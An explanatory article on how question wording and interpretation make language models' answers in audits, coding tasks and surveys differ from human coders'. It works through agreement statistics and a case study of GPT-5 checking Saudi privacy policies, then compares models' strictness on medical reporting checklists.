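# How question wording changes language models' answers in audits and surveys, compared with people's

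## What is compared when a model and a person answer the same question

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many questions that researchers and auditors wrote for people. A model and a person can read the same text and give different answers because they interpret the question differently. Suppose a checklist for privacy policies includes the question "Does the policy explain, in plain language, how a user can delete an account?" One company's policy has a single sentence about this: "Account holders may effect erasure of their profile by submitting a request via the settings page." A person working through many such policies would probably tick yes, since the sentence tells users where to go. A model could reasonably answer no, because "effect erasure" is not plain language.

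The model's answer follows the literal reading, which takes the question exactly as worded and requires every stated condition to be met. The person's answer follows the intended reading, or a guess at it. The intended reading is what the checklist is meant to measure, whether or not the wording says so. The two answers differ because of the phrase "in plain language", which is a qualifier, a word or phrase that narrows a question. A disagreement is restrictive when the model rates a requirement as less fully met than the person does, as here, and permissive when the model rates it as more fully met. A literal reading can also be more lenient than the intended one. If the item were "Does the policy mention account deletion?", a policy stating that the company never deletes accounts would get a literal yes, although the intended answer is presumably no.

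### Two uses, two standards of correctness

Checklists of this kind, coding forms and opinion surveys are all instruments, meaning fixed sets of questions with answer options. Coders answer the questions about documents, while respondents answer them about themselves. Researchers use models in both roles, and the role determines what makes an answer correct.

When a question is about a document, the correct answer is the one that the instrument's rules support when applied to the text. Some of those rules are in the codebook, which contains the written definitions, rules and examples that tell coders how to assign answers. Others are coding conventions, which are shared rules for unclear cases that coders may have agreed on only in discussion. Most evaluations simply treat the human coder's answer as correct.

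*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for sorting statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes. After several rounds of training, the original team reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Much of what the team had settled among themselves was apparently never written into the codebook, so a model given the published version starts with the same instructions as the independent coders.

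Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, list three possible explanations for a mismatch between a model and a human coder: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the rule allow more than one defensible answer. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, drew 100 texts for each, and had 13 models and three people apply identical codebooks. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with each other, and the models disagreed with each other on the same texts that the people did. But the three coders, who were the paper's authors, deliberately did not discuss hard cases, so that they would have no information the models lacked. The comparison therefore leaves out coding conventions, and a model that matches careful outsiders may still fall short of a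 project's own trained team.

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses the usual terms, calling agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement with another rater "reliability". Comparing a model's answers with human coders' labels therefore tests validity only if those labels are good enough to serve as the gold standard.

A clinic's records could confirm whether someone saw a doctor last week, but there is no such outside check on whether someone favours a tax cut. A model has no medical history to report, so researchers usually make it a simulated respondent by asking it to answer as a described person or as a member of a population, and compare its answers with those of real people in the aggregate. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) used this approach to compare models' answers to American Community Survey questions with those of the US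 population. A match in the aggregate is little evidence that a model answers correctly for individuals, because it could reproduce the national percentages and still give the wrong answer for every person it was asked to play.

Another standard is whether a model's answers shift with question wording as people's do. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model an original and a modified version of each survey question, sampled 50 answers to each, and checked whether the answers shifted in the direction that earlier studies had found in people. They did not treat any answer as correct. A simulated respondent that never reacted to wording would fail by this standard, because real respondents do react. A coder, however, should give the same answer about a document however the question is phrased, provided the meaning stays the same.

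### How people get from a question to an answer

*Background Papers*, written by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues for a seminar on cognitive science and surveys, presents survey psychologists' standard account of how people answer a question. It has four steps: understanding the question, recalling the relevant facts, making a judgement if the question calls for one, and selecting a response. In one example, a person is asked about seeing a doctor in the past two weeks. They may take the period to be this calendar week and the one before, or the last fourteen days. They may remember two similar visits as one. If they remember a visit but not its date, they have to judge whether it falls inside the period, and if they only telephoned the doctor, they have to decide whether the call counts. The order of the steps can vary, since some respondents choose an answer before the interviewer has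 finished the question.

The middle steps are less dependable for opinions. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe recall as a kind of sampling that favours the beliefs that come most easily to mind. Respondents weigh these beliefs, combine them into a judgement and fit it to one of the options on offer, sometimes editing it to stay consistent with earlier answers or to make a better impression. A person whose attitude has not changed can therefore give different answers on different days, which adds noise to the human side of any comparison with a model.

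Schaeffer and Presser, in *The Science of Asking Questions*, note that models of how people answer questions differ in their number of stages, but most include understanding the question, retrieving or constructing an answer, and reporting it. There is little direct evidence that people go through these steps in sequence. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, found that the approach was still producing useful research decades later but neglected motivation and the social side of the interview.

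The list is still useful for locating where two answers differ. Coders similarly must understand the item, find the passage, judge whether it meets the requirement and pick an option. We can't infer from these steps what happens inside a language model, even one that writes out reasoning before its answer (developers call this text "thinking", and many models let the user turn it on or off, or limit it). In the account-deletion example, the person and the model relied on the same sentence and chose from the same two options, but they differed at the first step, over what "plain language" required.

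People fill such gaps with expectations from ordinary conversation. The philosopher of language Grice gave the classic description of these expectations in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In his account, speakers follow a cooperative principle by making each contribution suit the accepted purpose of the exchange. The principle has four groups of maxims. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly. The maxims often conflict (*Paul Grice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The respondent who telephoned the doctor faces a mild conflict between giving a complete answer and giving a relevant one.

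Because listeners expect cooperation, they can work out more than a speaker states. Grice imagines someone asking how a friend is getting on in a job at a bank, and hearing that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener will suspect a further point, perhaps that the friend is the type to give in to temptation. An implicature is something a speaker conveys in this way without stating it. A more everyday example is "some of the students passed", which suggests that not all of them did.

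Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, applied the conversational maxims to surveys and experiments. In conversation, a puzzled listener can ask what the speaker meant. A well-trained interviewer has to keep the questions identical for everyone, so may reply only "Whatever it means to you", and someone filling in a paper questionnaire has nobody to ask. Respondents therefore rely on the maxims more than usual and assume that everything in the question is there for a reason.

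This reasoning can support either answer on the checklist. A coder who thinks about the audit's purpose, presumably to find out whether users can get their accounts deleted, will accept "effect erasure". Another coder may reason that the checklist's authors must have had a reason to add "in plain language", and mark the policy down. Reading cooperatively therefore does not guarantee that people will be lenient or agree with each other. Coding teams settle such cases with a convention, for instance that any sentence an ordinary user could act on counts as plain. How far models draw implicatures at all is a question to test by experiment.

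### Measuring agreement

Suppose a coder and a model have each answered the account-deletion item for 100 policies, with these invented results:

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: yes** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **Human: no** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They gave the same answer for 40 + 30 = 70 policies, an observed agreement of 0.70. Some of that would have come about by luck. If the two had answered independently, keeping their own shares of yes and no, both would have said yes in 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of cases and both no in 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was available beyond chance:

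kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 models with human judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers, and found that an "85% agreement" there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

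Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same, as they are for many audit checklist items. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs for fitness to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, yet kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 agreements were yes answers and chance alone would have produced most of them. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data into 27 shared yes and 26 shared no answers, with the same seven disagreements, kappa was 0.77. If a model has a lower kappa on an item with lopsided answers than on one with balanced answers, that is therefore weak evidence that it reads the lopsided item worse.

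Neither observed agreement nor kappa shows which way the disagreements lean. In the table, 20 are restrictive and 10 permissive, so the model passes 50% of policies and the coder passes 60%. Kowalska and colleagues call this difference between the two raters' shares of yes answers the bias index, which is 0.10 here. Kappa can rise as this difference grows. If all 30 disagreements were restrictive, observed agreement would still be 0.70 and kappa would rise to 0.44, even though the model would pass 40 policies and the coder 70. With 15 disagreements in each direction, kappa would fall to 0.39, but the model and the coder would pass the same number of policies. An auditor who only wants the overall pass rate would therefore be best served by the model with the lowest kappa of the three.

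### Error, instability and a different rule

A score also doesn't show why answers disagree. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, object that a single measure of alignment merges errors with different sources. They separate errors that stem from ambiguity in the task, which people given the same instructions also make, from errors specific to the model. They class the model-specific errors as random and reducible by better tuning. This classification fits a model that errs occasionally, but fits poorly when a model departs from the coders in the same way every time.

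Some answers are wrong however the question is read. One example is a model answering that a policy gives no instructions when the policy tells users to open the settings and press "Delete account".

An unstable model is harder to spot. It might answer no when the item requires an explanation "in plain language" and yes when it requires one "in everyday words". These are wording variants, reworded questions with the same intended meaning, so at most one of the two answers can be right. Repeating the identical question will not expose the problem, and neither will simulating more respondents. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, found that in most of the models they tried, a given paraphrase tended to shift many simulated shoppers' answers in the same direction. They split 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers into two halves and tested for a preference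 between them. Although both halves described the same product, standard tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% found a preference in more than 80% of runs under some settings.

A model can also be perfectly stable while applying a different rule from the coders. It might fail every policy written in legal vocabulary, however the item is worded, while the coders pass any policy that a user could follow. Such a model would score well on a test that only repeats the question. Norman and colleagues found two models whose repeated verdicts agreed almost perfectly (a reliability above 0.95) but which markedly favoured an answer because of its position on the page. Position is an indefensible criterion, but the rule a model follows in a coding task may be much more reasonable.

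Tai and Li found an unclear rule in a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Its definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended the label to any case where "a body is found with bullet wounds" or other signs of violence. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, labeled as assassination 30% of the reports that the reference labels placed under "other". Tai and Li traced the confusion to the wording, so they added a condition that the report must indicate that someone singled out the victim, and rewrote the vague entry for "other". On new documents, the model's F1 for "other", which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Most of the shortfall remained, so unclear rules were only part of the problem. Tai and Li classify a case as a problem with the human label when the written rule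 clearly supports the model's answer.

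## Sorting disagreements by cause in an audit of 91 privacy policies

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), fully enforced since 2024, requires companies to publish a privacy policy that tells customers what rights they have over their data. Alashwali and Alhuzali (2026), in *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites*, checked how well shopping sites comply, first by hand and then with GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Where GPT-5 and the human coders disagreed, the researchers reread the policy and assigned a cause. They published enough counts for a reader to follow the sorting and test their main explanation, that GPT-5 took the questions too literally.

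### Two coders and one run of GPT-5

The researchers collected 100 sites through Google searches in Arabic and English and found a privacy policy on 91. They asked four questions about each policy. Does it tell users how long the company keeps personal data? Does it tell them they can request the destruction of their data? Does it tell them they can request a copy "in a readable and clear format"? Does it give them a way to file a complaint? The answer options were yes, no and other, with room to specify.

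Two native Arabic speakers on the research team, both fluent in English, coded the policies. They worked through nine together and then coded the other 91 independently, about ten a day. After each batch they met, compared answers and reread the policies until they agreed. They had to copy out the passage behind each answer on a coding form, which also included hints about what to search for and boxes for comments. Their discussions also led them to revise their code definitions.

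GPT-5 answered the same four questions in a single run on August 13, 2025, about a month after the coders had finished. A script extracted the text of each saved policy page (58 were in Arabic and 33 in English) and sent it to the model with one question at a time. The prompt cast the model as "a privacy compliance expert" and told it to use only the policy text, but did not name the Saudi law. GPT-5 received none of the coders' hints, comments or agreed definitions. It returned an answer, its reasons, the heading where it found the answer, and a confidence score.

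The model and the coders agreed on 298 of 364 answers, or 82%. The other 66 were very unevenly spread:

| Question | Same answer | Kappa | Restrictive | Permissive | Coder error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 87 of 91 (96%) | 0.91 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Destruction | 84 of 91 (92%) | 0.85 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copy | 53 of 91 (58%) | 0.31 | 31 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Complaint | 74 of 91 (81%) | 0.64 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
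| All four | 298 of 364 (82%) | | 40 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

The copy question produced 38 of the 66 disagreements. Four of the 11 disagreements on retention and destruction were the coders' mistakes, so the model did better on those two questions than the first two rows suggest. Correcting these mistakes raises kappa to 0.96 for retention and 0.90 for destruction.

### A procedure for sorting

The last four columns of the table follow the study's own categories, which mix the direction of a disagreement with the question of who was at fault. A mistake also has a direction, so it is better to record the two separately. Someone with a similar pile of disagreements could sort them like this:

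1. Put the answer options in order and record the direction of each disagreement. Alashwali and Alhuzali ranked "other" between no and yes, so a model's "other" is restrictive if the coders answered yes and permissive if they answered no. This only works if "other" means something like "partly".
2. Check that the model and the coders had the same text in front of them.
3. Reread the passage and look for plain mistakes on either side, such as a missed sentence or an overlooked condition.
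4. For the disagreements that remain, find what the two answers turn on. It may be a qualifier in the question, an indirect phrase in the document, a right that covers only some data, or a term with more than one legal meaning.
5. Write down anything relevant that one side knew and the other did not.
6. Treat the cause as a guess until a test supports it. Change the one thing that is supposed to matter, ask again, and see whether the answers move.

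The study covers the first four steps fairly well. One researcher compared the answers and assigned causes to the disagreements, using GPT-5's stated reasons as a guide, and the other reviewed the result. But the same team had written the human answers, and a model's stated reasons don't prove what produced its answer. The study mostly omits the fifth and sixth steps, which matter a good deal for the copy question.

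### Plain mistakes

The coders' four errors came mainly from policies that were hard to search. One policy was 5,930 words long, about three times the average. Another had its text in 26 collapsible menus, where the browser's search function could not find it. One company put its retention period in an introductory paragraph without a heading, and another spread retention statements over 12 sections. A model that receives the whole text at once has an advantage with documents like these.

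The coders also misread a sentence that let customers have their details removed "if you do not agree with the changes", and answered yes to the destruction question. GPT-5 took the condition into account and gave a more restrictive answer, "other", which the coders later accepted as right.

Both errors attributed to GPT-5 concerned complaints. It treated contact details in the page footer as a way to complain, although they were not part of the policy and had no stated connection with personal data. The extraction script had left the footer in the text, and the prompt presented all of that text as the policy, so the way the text was prepared was at least partly at fault. Before the run, the researchers had caught and fixed several similar problems that would otherwise have looked like bad answers from the model. One page looked empty in a browser but contained a policy in its code, and some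 policies were in PDF files or pop-up windows that the script could not read.

The researchers looked for errors only where the answers differed. If the coders and GPT-5 both missed the same sentence, that policy still counts as an agreement.

### Where the model was stricter

Alashwali and Alhuzali attribute all 40 restrictive disagreements to literal interpretation, the only cause in their coding scheme for a restrictive answer. The label therefore adds little information beyond the direction of the disagreement, and the cases it covers differ quite a lot.

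The 31 disagreements on the copy question fit this explanation best. Many policies tell users they can have a copy of their data but don't specify its format. The coders had decided to answer yes in these cases, because the essence of the right was there, and to note the missing phrase in a comment box. GPT-5 typically answered no or "other", noting that the policy did not promise a readable and clear format.

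In seven cases on the complaint question, the policy gave an email address after a soft phrase such as "if you have any concerns". The coders accepted this as a complaint mechanism, while GPT-5 required something more specific. The coders had good reason to be lenient, because the Saudi regulator's guideline on privacy policies offers sample wording that begins with the same phrase. A person who had never seen the guideline might well have hesitated too, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-5 interpreted the wording literally or lacked the guideline that the coders had read.

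The last two cases concern the destruction of data. Both policies let users delete their account data but did not mention other personal data. The coders answered "other", and GPT-5 answered "no" because neither policy stated a general right to destruction.

### Where the model was more lenient

Half of the 20 permissive disagreements involve rights borrowed from European law. Privacy policies on Saudi sites often contain terms from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sometimes because one policy covers customers in several regions. The same term can mean different things under the GDPR and Saudi law. The GDPR's right of access includes a right to a copy of the data, but the coders treated access and a copy as separate rights under Saudi law. They therefore answered "other" when a policy offered only access, or only portability (a right to take one's data to another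 service). In six such cases, GPT-5 answered "yes".

The other four disagreements concern the "right to object", which the GDPR grants explicitly and the Saudi law does not. When a policy mentioned only this right, the coders answered "other" to the complaint question and GPT-5 answered yes. Alashwali and Alhuzali call the cause a misaligned context, meaning that the model seemed to be judging the policies against a different legal background. That is plausible, but the prompt gave the model no legal background and instructed it not to supply its own. A knowledgeable person with the same instructions would have had no reason to choose the Saudi meaning of "access" over the European one.

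In five cases, GPT-5 treated a limited statement as a general one. It counted a way to unsubscribe from marketing as a complaint mechanism (twice), a right to delete an account as a right to have personal data destroyed (twice), and a retention period for comments as a retention period for personal data. In two more cases, it combined statements from separate parts of a policy. For example, where a policy listed responding to complaints as a use of personal data and gave general contact details in another section, GPT-5 counted the two together as a complaint mechanism, while the coders had found none.

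The remaining three cases all come from one policy, which consisted of headings with no text beneath them. GPT-5 answered "other" to the retention, destruction and copy questions because the headings contained matching words. The coders answered no because a heading alone gives a user no information. The study also classifies these cases as literal interpretation, but here the model treated a keyword in the document as a partial answer, whereas in the earlier copy cases it strictly applied a condition in the question.

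Together, the restrictive and permissive cases make it harder to describe GPT-5 as a consistently literal reader. The coders answered "other" for four policies that they found allowed the deletion of account data only, while GPT-5 answered no for two of them and yes for the other two. On complaints, GPT-5 rejected "if you have any concerns" followed by an email address, but accepted a mechanism that it had pieced together from separate sections. Small differences between the policies may explain this, or GPT-5 may have been inconsistent on borderline cases. A single run cannot show which, and Alashwali and Alhuzali acknowledge that the model might answer differently another time.

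### What "other" meant on the copy question

The 31 restrictive cases on the copy question are also less alike than they first appear. In 18 of them the coders had answered yes. In the other 13 they had answered "other", because the policy granted access but not a copy, and GPT-5 had answered no. Combined with the published totals, this gives nearly the whole pattern of answers:

| | Model: yes | Model: other | Model: no | Total |
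|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coders: yes** | 13 | about 11 | about 7 | 31 |
| **Coders: other** | 6 | 0 | 13 | 19 |
| **Coders: no** | 0 | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| **Total** | 19 | about 12 | about 60 | 91 |

(The two estimates in the top row come from working backwards from the study's average precision score, where precision is the share of the model's answers of one kind that match the coders'. They could be off by one.)

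GPT-5 matched none of the coders' 19 "other" answers. It chose "other" about a dozen times, nearly always for policies that offered a copy without mentioning the format, whereas the coders used it for policies that offered access without a copy. Both were sensible readings of a vague option, and nothing in the question or the prompt indicated which one the coders meant.

Some of these mismatches don't affect the audit's count of how many sites comply, because Alashwali and Alhuzali treated both yes and "other" as declaring the right. On the copy question, 17 of the 38 disagreements are between yes and "other". In 20 of the remaining 21, the coders found that the policy declared the right and GPT-5 did not. As a result, 50 of 91 policies (55%) declare a right to a copy by the coders' answers, compared with about 31 (34%) by GPT-5's.

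### How much the qualifier could explain

Alashwali and Alhuzali conclude that people who write questions for language models should take extra care with phrases such as "in a readable and clear format". By their counts, removing this phrase could have raised agreement on the copy question from 53 to at most 84 of 91 policies (92%), if GPT-5 had then matched the coders in all 31 restrictive cases. Agreement over all four questions would then have risen from 298 to 329 of 364 answers (90%).

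The real gain would probably be smaller. The coders answered "other" in the 13 access-only cases, and deleting the phrase about format gives a model no new reason to do the same. It might still answer no or switch to yes, and neither would match. If the model's answers changed to match only in the 18 cases where the coders answered yes, agreement would reach 71 of 91 (78%) on the copy question and 316 of 364 (87%) overall, assuming the new wording didn't undo any existing agreements.

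Some indirect evidence suggests that the format condition affected GPT-5's answers. In a second, more detailed pass, the coders recorded how 50 policies described a right to a copy or to access. Three policies used the law's own phrase and five had a near equivalent, such as "usable electronic format". Nine offered portability, which often comes with words like "machine-readable". The other 33 had no such wording. GPT-5 answered yes for 19 policies, so it cannot have required the exact phrase. But 19 is close to the 17 policies with some kind of format wording, as would be expected if GPT-5 applied the condition and accepted other ways of expressing it. The published counts don't show whether these are largely the same policies.

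A direct test would have been easy to run. The researchers could have put the copy question to GPT-5 again without the qualifier, and they did not. They used one model, once, with one version of each question, and left other models and question formats to later work. A useful test would have had three parts, each run several times:

- the original question, to see how often GPT-5 changes its answer when nothing else changes
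- the question without "in a readable and clear format"
- the original question together with the coders' two rules, that a missing format still counts as yes and that access alone counts as "other"

If the qualifier caused most of the disagreements, the second version should resolve many of the 18 cases and few of the 13. If GPT-5 disagreed because it didn't know the coders' rules, the third version should resolve both groups. Both explanations fit the current data. An auditor would rewrite the question if the first is right, and give the model the rules if the second is.

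### Whether the strict answer was wrong

The study scores GPT-5 against the coders' agreed answers, so every restrictive answer on the copy question counts against the model. But the law gives those answers some support. In the Saudi investment ministry's English text, MISA's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), Article 4 lists a right to access personal data in one paragraph and, in the next, a right to request one's data "in a readable and clear format". Article 12 requires a privacy policy to include information about these rights, and Article 13 requires companies to inform people of them when collecting their data. An auditor could reasonably hold that a policy that omits the format describes only part of the right. The study's own list of requirements supports this reading, because it includes informing users of their right to a copy in a readable and clear format.

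The coders' answer is reasonable too. Customers have a legal right to a readable copy whether or not the policy mentions readability, and a customer who learns that copies are available knows the most important part. Article 12 does not specify how completely a policy must describe each right. So the disagreement is about what the audit should measure. The coders were right if it should measure whether users learn that they can get a copy, but GPT-5 was closer if it should measure whether policies reflect the full legal wording.

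The coders' treatment of access-only policies is more open to dispute. They relied on the law and its implementing regulation, which separate access from copies. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for lawyers, also describes two provisions, although it puts both under the heading of access rights. DataGuidance, a legal information service, instead says that the right of access under the regulation also entails receiving a copy in a readable and clear format. The regulator's guideline calls the right to a copy a right to "request access" to personal data, so a company that followed it closely could write a policy that the coders marked "other".

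There is therefore a legal case for answering yes, no or "other" for a policy that offers only access. Giving similar policies different answers is harder to defend, but GPT-5 answered yes for six of the 19 and no for 13. Some of the six may have mentioned portability, which would be a fair reason for the different answers.

### How well the coders agreed with each other

Before the coders discussed their disagreements, they gave the same answer to the copy question on 77% of sites, with a kappa of 0.67. Their kappas on the other three questions were slightly higher, between 0.71 and 0.73, which suggests that the copy question was a little harder. GPT-5's kappa of 0.31 on the copy question is far lower, so the question's difficulty can account for only part of the gap. On retention and destruction, GPT-5 agreed with the coders' final answers better than the coders had at first agreed with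 each other.

These figures are not strictly comparable. The coders' kappa measures agreement between two people's first answers, while GPT-5's measures the model's agreement with the final answers that two people settled on after discussion. The figures also cover different sets of 91 sites. The coders' set excludes the nine sites they coded jointly, and GPT-5's excludes sites without a policy. It would be fairer to compare each coder's first answers with the final ones, but the study does not report this.

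The coders also agreed more over time. On the first 18 sites that they coded separately, their kappa over all four questions was 0.50, and on the remaining 73 it was 0.77. For the copy question, it rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Later sites may have been easier, and 18 is a small number, but regular meetings to settle unclear cases would be expected to increase agreement. GPT-5 assessed each policy on its own, with no earlier cases or decisions to learn from.

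## Checking whether a model is stricter or more lenient than human reviewers

In the Saudi privacy audit, GPT-5 was stricter than the coders in 40 answers and more lenient in 20. In other studies, some models passed far more items than human reviewers and others passed fewer, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model used in many of these studies, did both. These results do not support trusting a model's passes and rechecking only its fails.

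Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where journals use checklists of what an article should report. An article meets an item if it states the required information, such as how patients were assigned to treatments, even if the researchers did this poorly.

### Systematic reviews and clinical trials

PRISMA 2020 is the reporting checklist for systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. In *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025) had the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen rate 20 reviews of acupuncture research on 42 items. They compared these ratings with ones a team of experts had already published. An item scored 1 if the review reported it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. The experts' scores averaged 61.2%, while the chatbots' averages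 ranged from 84.3% to 90.6%.

The same chatbots came much closer to the experts on PRIOR, a 46-item checklist for articles that summarise several systematic reviews. The experts' average was 57.1%, and the chatbots' averages ranged from 63.2% to 71.0%. The articles and the expert team were also different, so the checklist may not explain the smaller gap.

Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, cite the first result as an overestimate of 23 to 30 percentage points. They tested ten models, most of them newer, on ten emergency medicine reviews and compared the models' answers with the yes/no answers two human reviewers had agreed on. GPT-4o matched 97.3% of the reviewers' yes answers but only 33.9% of their no answers. GPT-5 matched 77.2% of the yes answers and 85.7% of the no answers.

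The published rates imply that, on the same ten reviews, the human reviewers passed roughly 60% of the items, GPT-4o about 85% and GPT-5 about 52%. GPT-4o was therefore much more lenient than the reviewers, and GPT-5 was somewhat stricter, although Kataoka and colleagues call GPT-5's profile balanced. GPT-4o's figures were almost identical on ten reviews from rehabilitation journals.

CONSORT is the equivalent checklist for randomized trials. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 150 trials and 37 items. Two trained methodologists had assessed each trial, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. They judged 70% of the items compliant, 15% non-compliant and 15% not applicable. The models recognised compliant items well but were poor at finding non-compliant ones, for which the best F1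 was 0.385 and GPT-4o's was 0.166.

Many of the models' mistakes involved information missing from the articles. If an article did not mention changes to the trial's methods, models tended to answer that the item did not apply, whereas the experts counted the omission as a failure. Models also accepted a description of how researchers generated a random list as evidence that the researchers had concealed it from the people enrolling patients, which is a separate safeguard.

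*Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared three models' ratings of 20 immunology trials on the same 37 items, and the results depended heavily on the model. Mean compliance was 54.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 64.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80.8% with ChatGPT-4o. Five trials met a 90% threshold under ChatGPT-4o's ratings, and none did under the other two models' ratings. The study had no human standard, so it cannot show which model was closest to expert judgement or whether any was too strict.

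### Observational and economic studies

The STROBE checklist covers observational studies, in which researchers follow or survey people without assigning treatments. Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors*, collected 34 judgements on each of 17 rheumatology papers from ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and five human reviewers (three junior, one mid-level and one senior). They also had the checklists that the papers' own authors had filled in, and did not treat any set of answers as the correct one. Overall agreement was 85%.

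The groups disagreed on some questions about methods. One asks whether a paper describes its sensitivity analyses, which check whether the results hold under different assumptions. The models' answers to this question were closer to the senior reviewer's, while the authors generally agreed with the junior reviewers. Bilgin and colleagues conclude that the junior reviewers tended to accept the authors' statements, while the senior reviewer and the models applied a stricter standard.

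But on whether papers explained how they handled participants who dropped out, Gemini agreed with the senior reviewer less often than chance would predict. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that an experienced reader can work this out from a table or flowchart, while the models needed an explicit statement. The study had only one senior reviewer, so it can't separate the effect of seniority from that person's habits.

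The clearest case of a stricter model involves CHEERS, the checklist for health economics. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, Dun, Couperus and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 26 questions about each of 110 papers. Two reviewers, from a pool of eight informatics students and faculty, then rated each answer for accuracy and support. Their ratings imply which answer they thought was right. Where the two ratings differed, the study compared the model with the reviewers twice, once using the rating less favourable to the model and once using the more favourable one.

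There were 554 restrictive disagreements and 87 permissive ones with the less favourable ratings, and 144 and 8 with the more favourable ratings. GPT-4o passed an average of 16.1 items per paper, compared with 20.3 or 17.3 for the reviewers. Because the reviewers saw the model's answer and reasons before giving their own view, they may have accepted some answers they would not have given themselves. They also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas on individual items between −0.07 and 0.43.

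### Legal and financial checks

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge compliance with the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as record keeping and human oversight. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, some designed to comply with the Act and others to violate it subtly. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high), and their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.651). Ten models then scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's score with the experts' median score.

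Agreement with the experts ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on weighted kappa, an agreement measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Five models scored lower than the experts on average and five scored higher, with mean differences from −0.225 to +0.742 points. The most lenient model, o3 mini, scored above the experts on 54% of excerpts and below them on 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest, scoring below the experts on 30% of excerpts and above them on 10%, even though it had the best agreement. The excerpts were invented, so the models might lean differently on real company documents, although the experts generally found the excerpts plausible.

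Two studies of financial checks found that the systems leaned strict. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a system checked 11 applications against a lender's rules and tended to flag too much. Some of this apparent strictness arose because the system could not open other documents that the rules referred to, and it correctly reported that it lacked the information. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes a system at the German central bank that seldom accepted an ineligible security but sent some eligible ones for human review, which is sensible when a wrong acceptance is worse than an extra check.

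### Why the direction differs

The model clearly matters. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each appear in several of these comparisons:

| Task | Source | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA, acupuncture | Forero and colleagues | 29 points more lenient | |
| PRIOR, acupuncture | Forero and colleagues | 6 points more lenient | |
| PRISMA, emergency medicine | Kataoka and colleagues | about 25 points more lenient | about 8 points stricter |
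| CHEERS, health economics | Dun and colleagues | 5 to 16 points stricter | |
| EU AI Act, scores from 1 to 5 | Marino and colleagues | 0.46 higher | 0.07 lower |
| Saudi privacy policies | Alashwali and Alhuzali | | 40 answers stricter, 20 more lenient |

(Points are percentage points of items passed, some of them worked out from the published rates.)

GPT-5 tended to be stricter than human reviewers in all three comparisons, although only slightly on the AI Act. GPT-4o was more lenient in four comparisons and stricter in the fifth, so a model's result on one checklist doesn't reliably predict its result on the next. The developer isn't a reliable guide either, since OpenAI's o3 was stricter than the legal experts and its o3 mini was the most lenient of the ten models.

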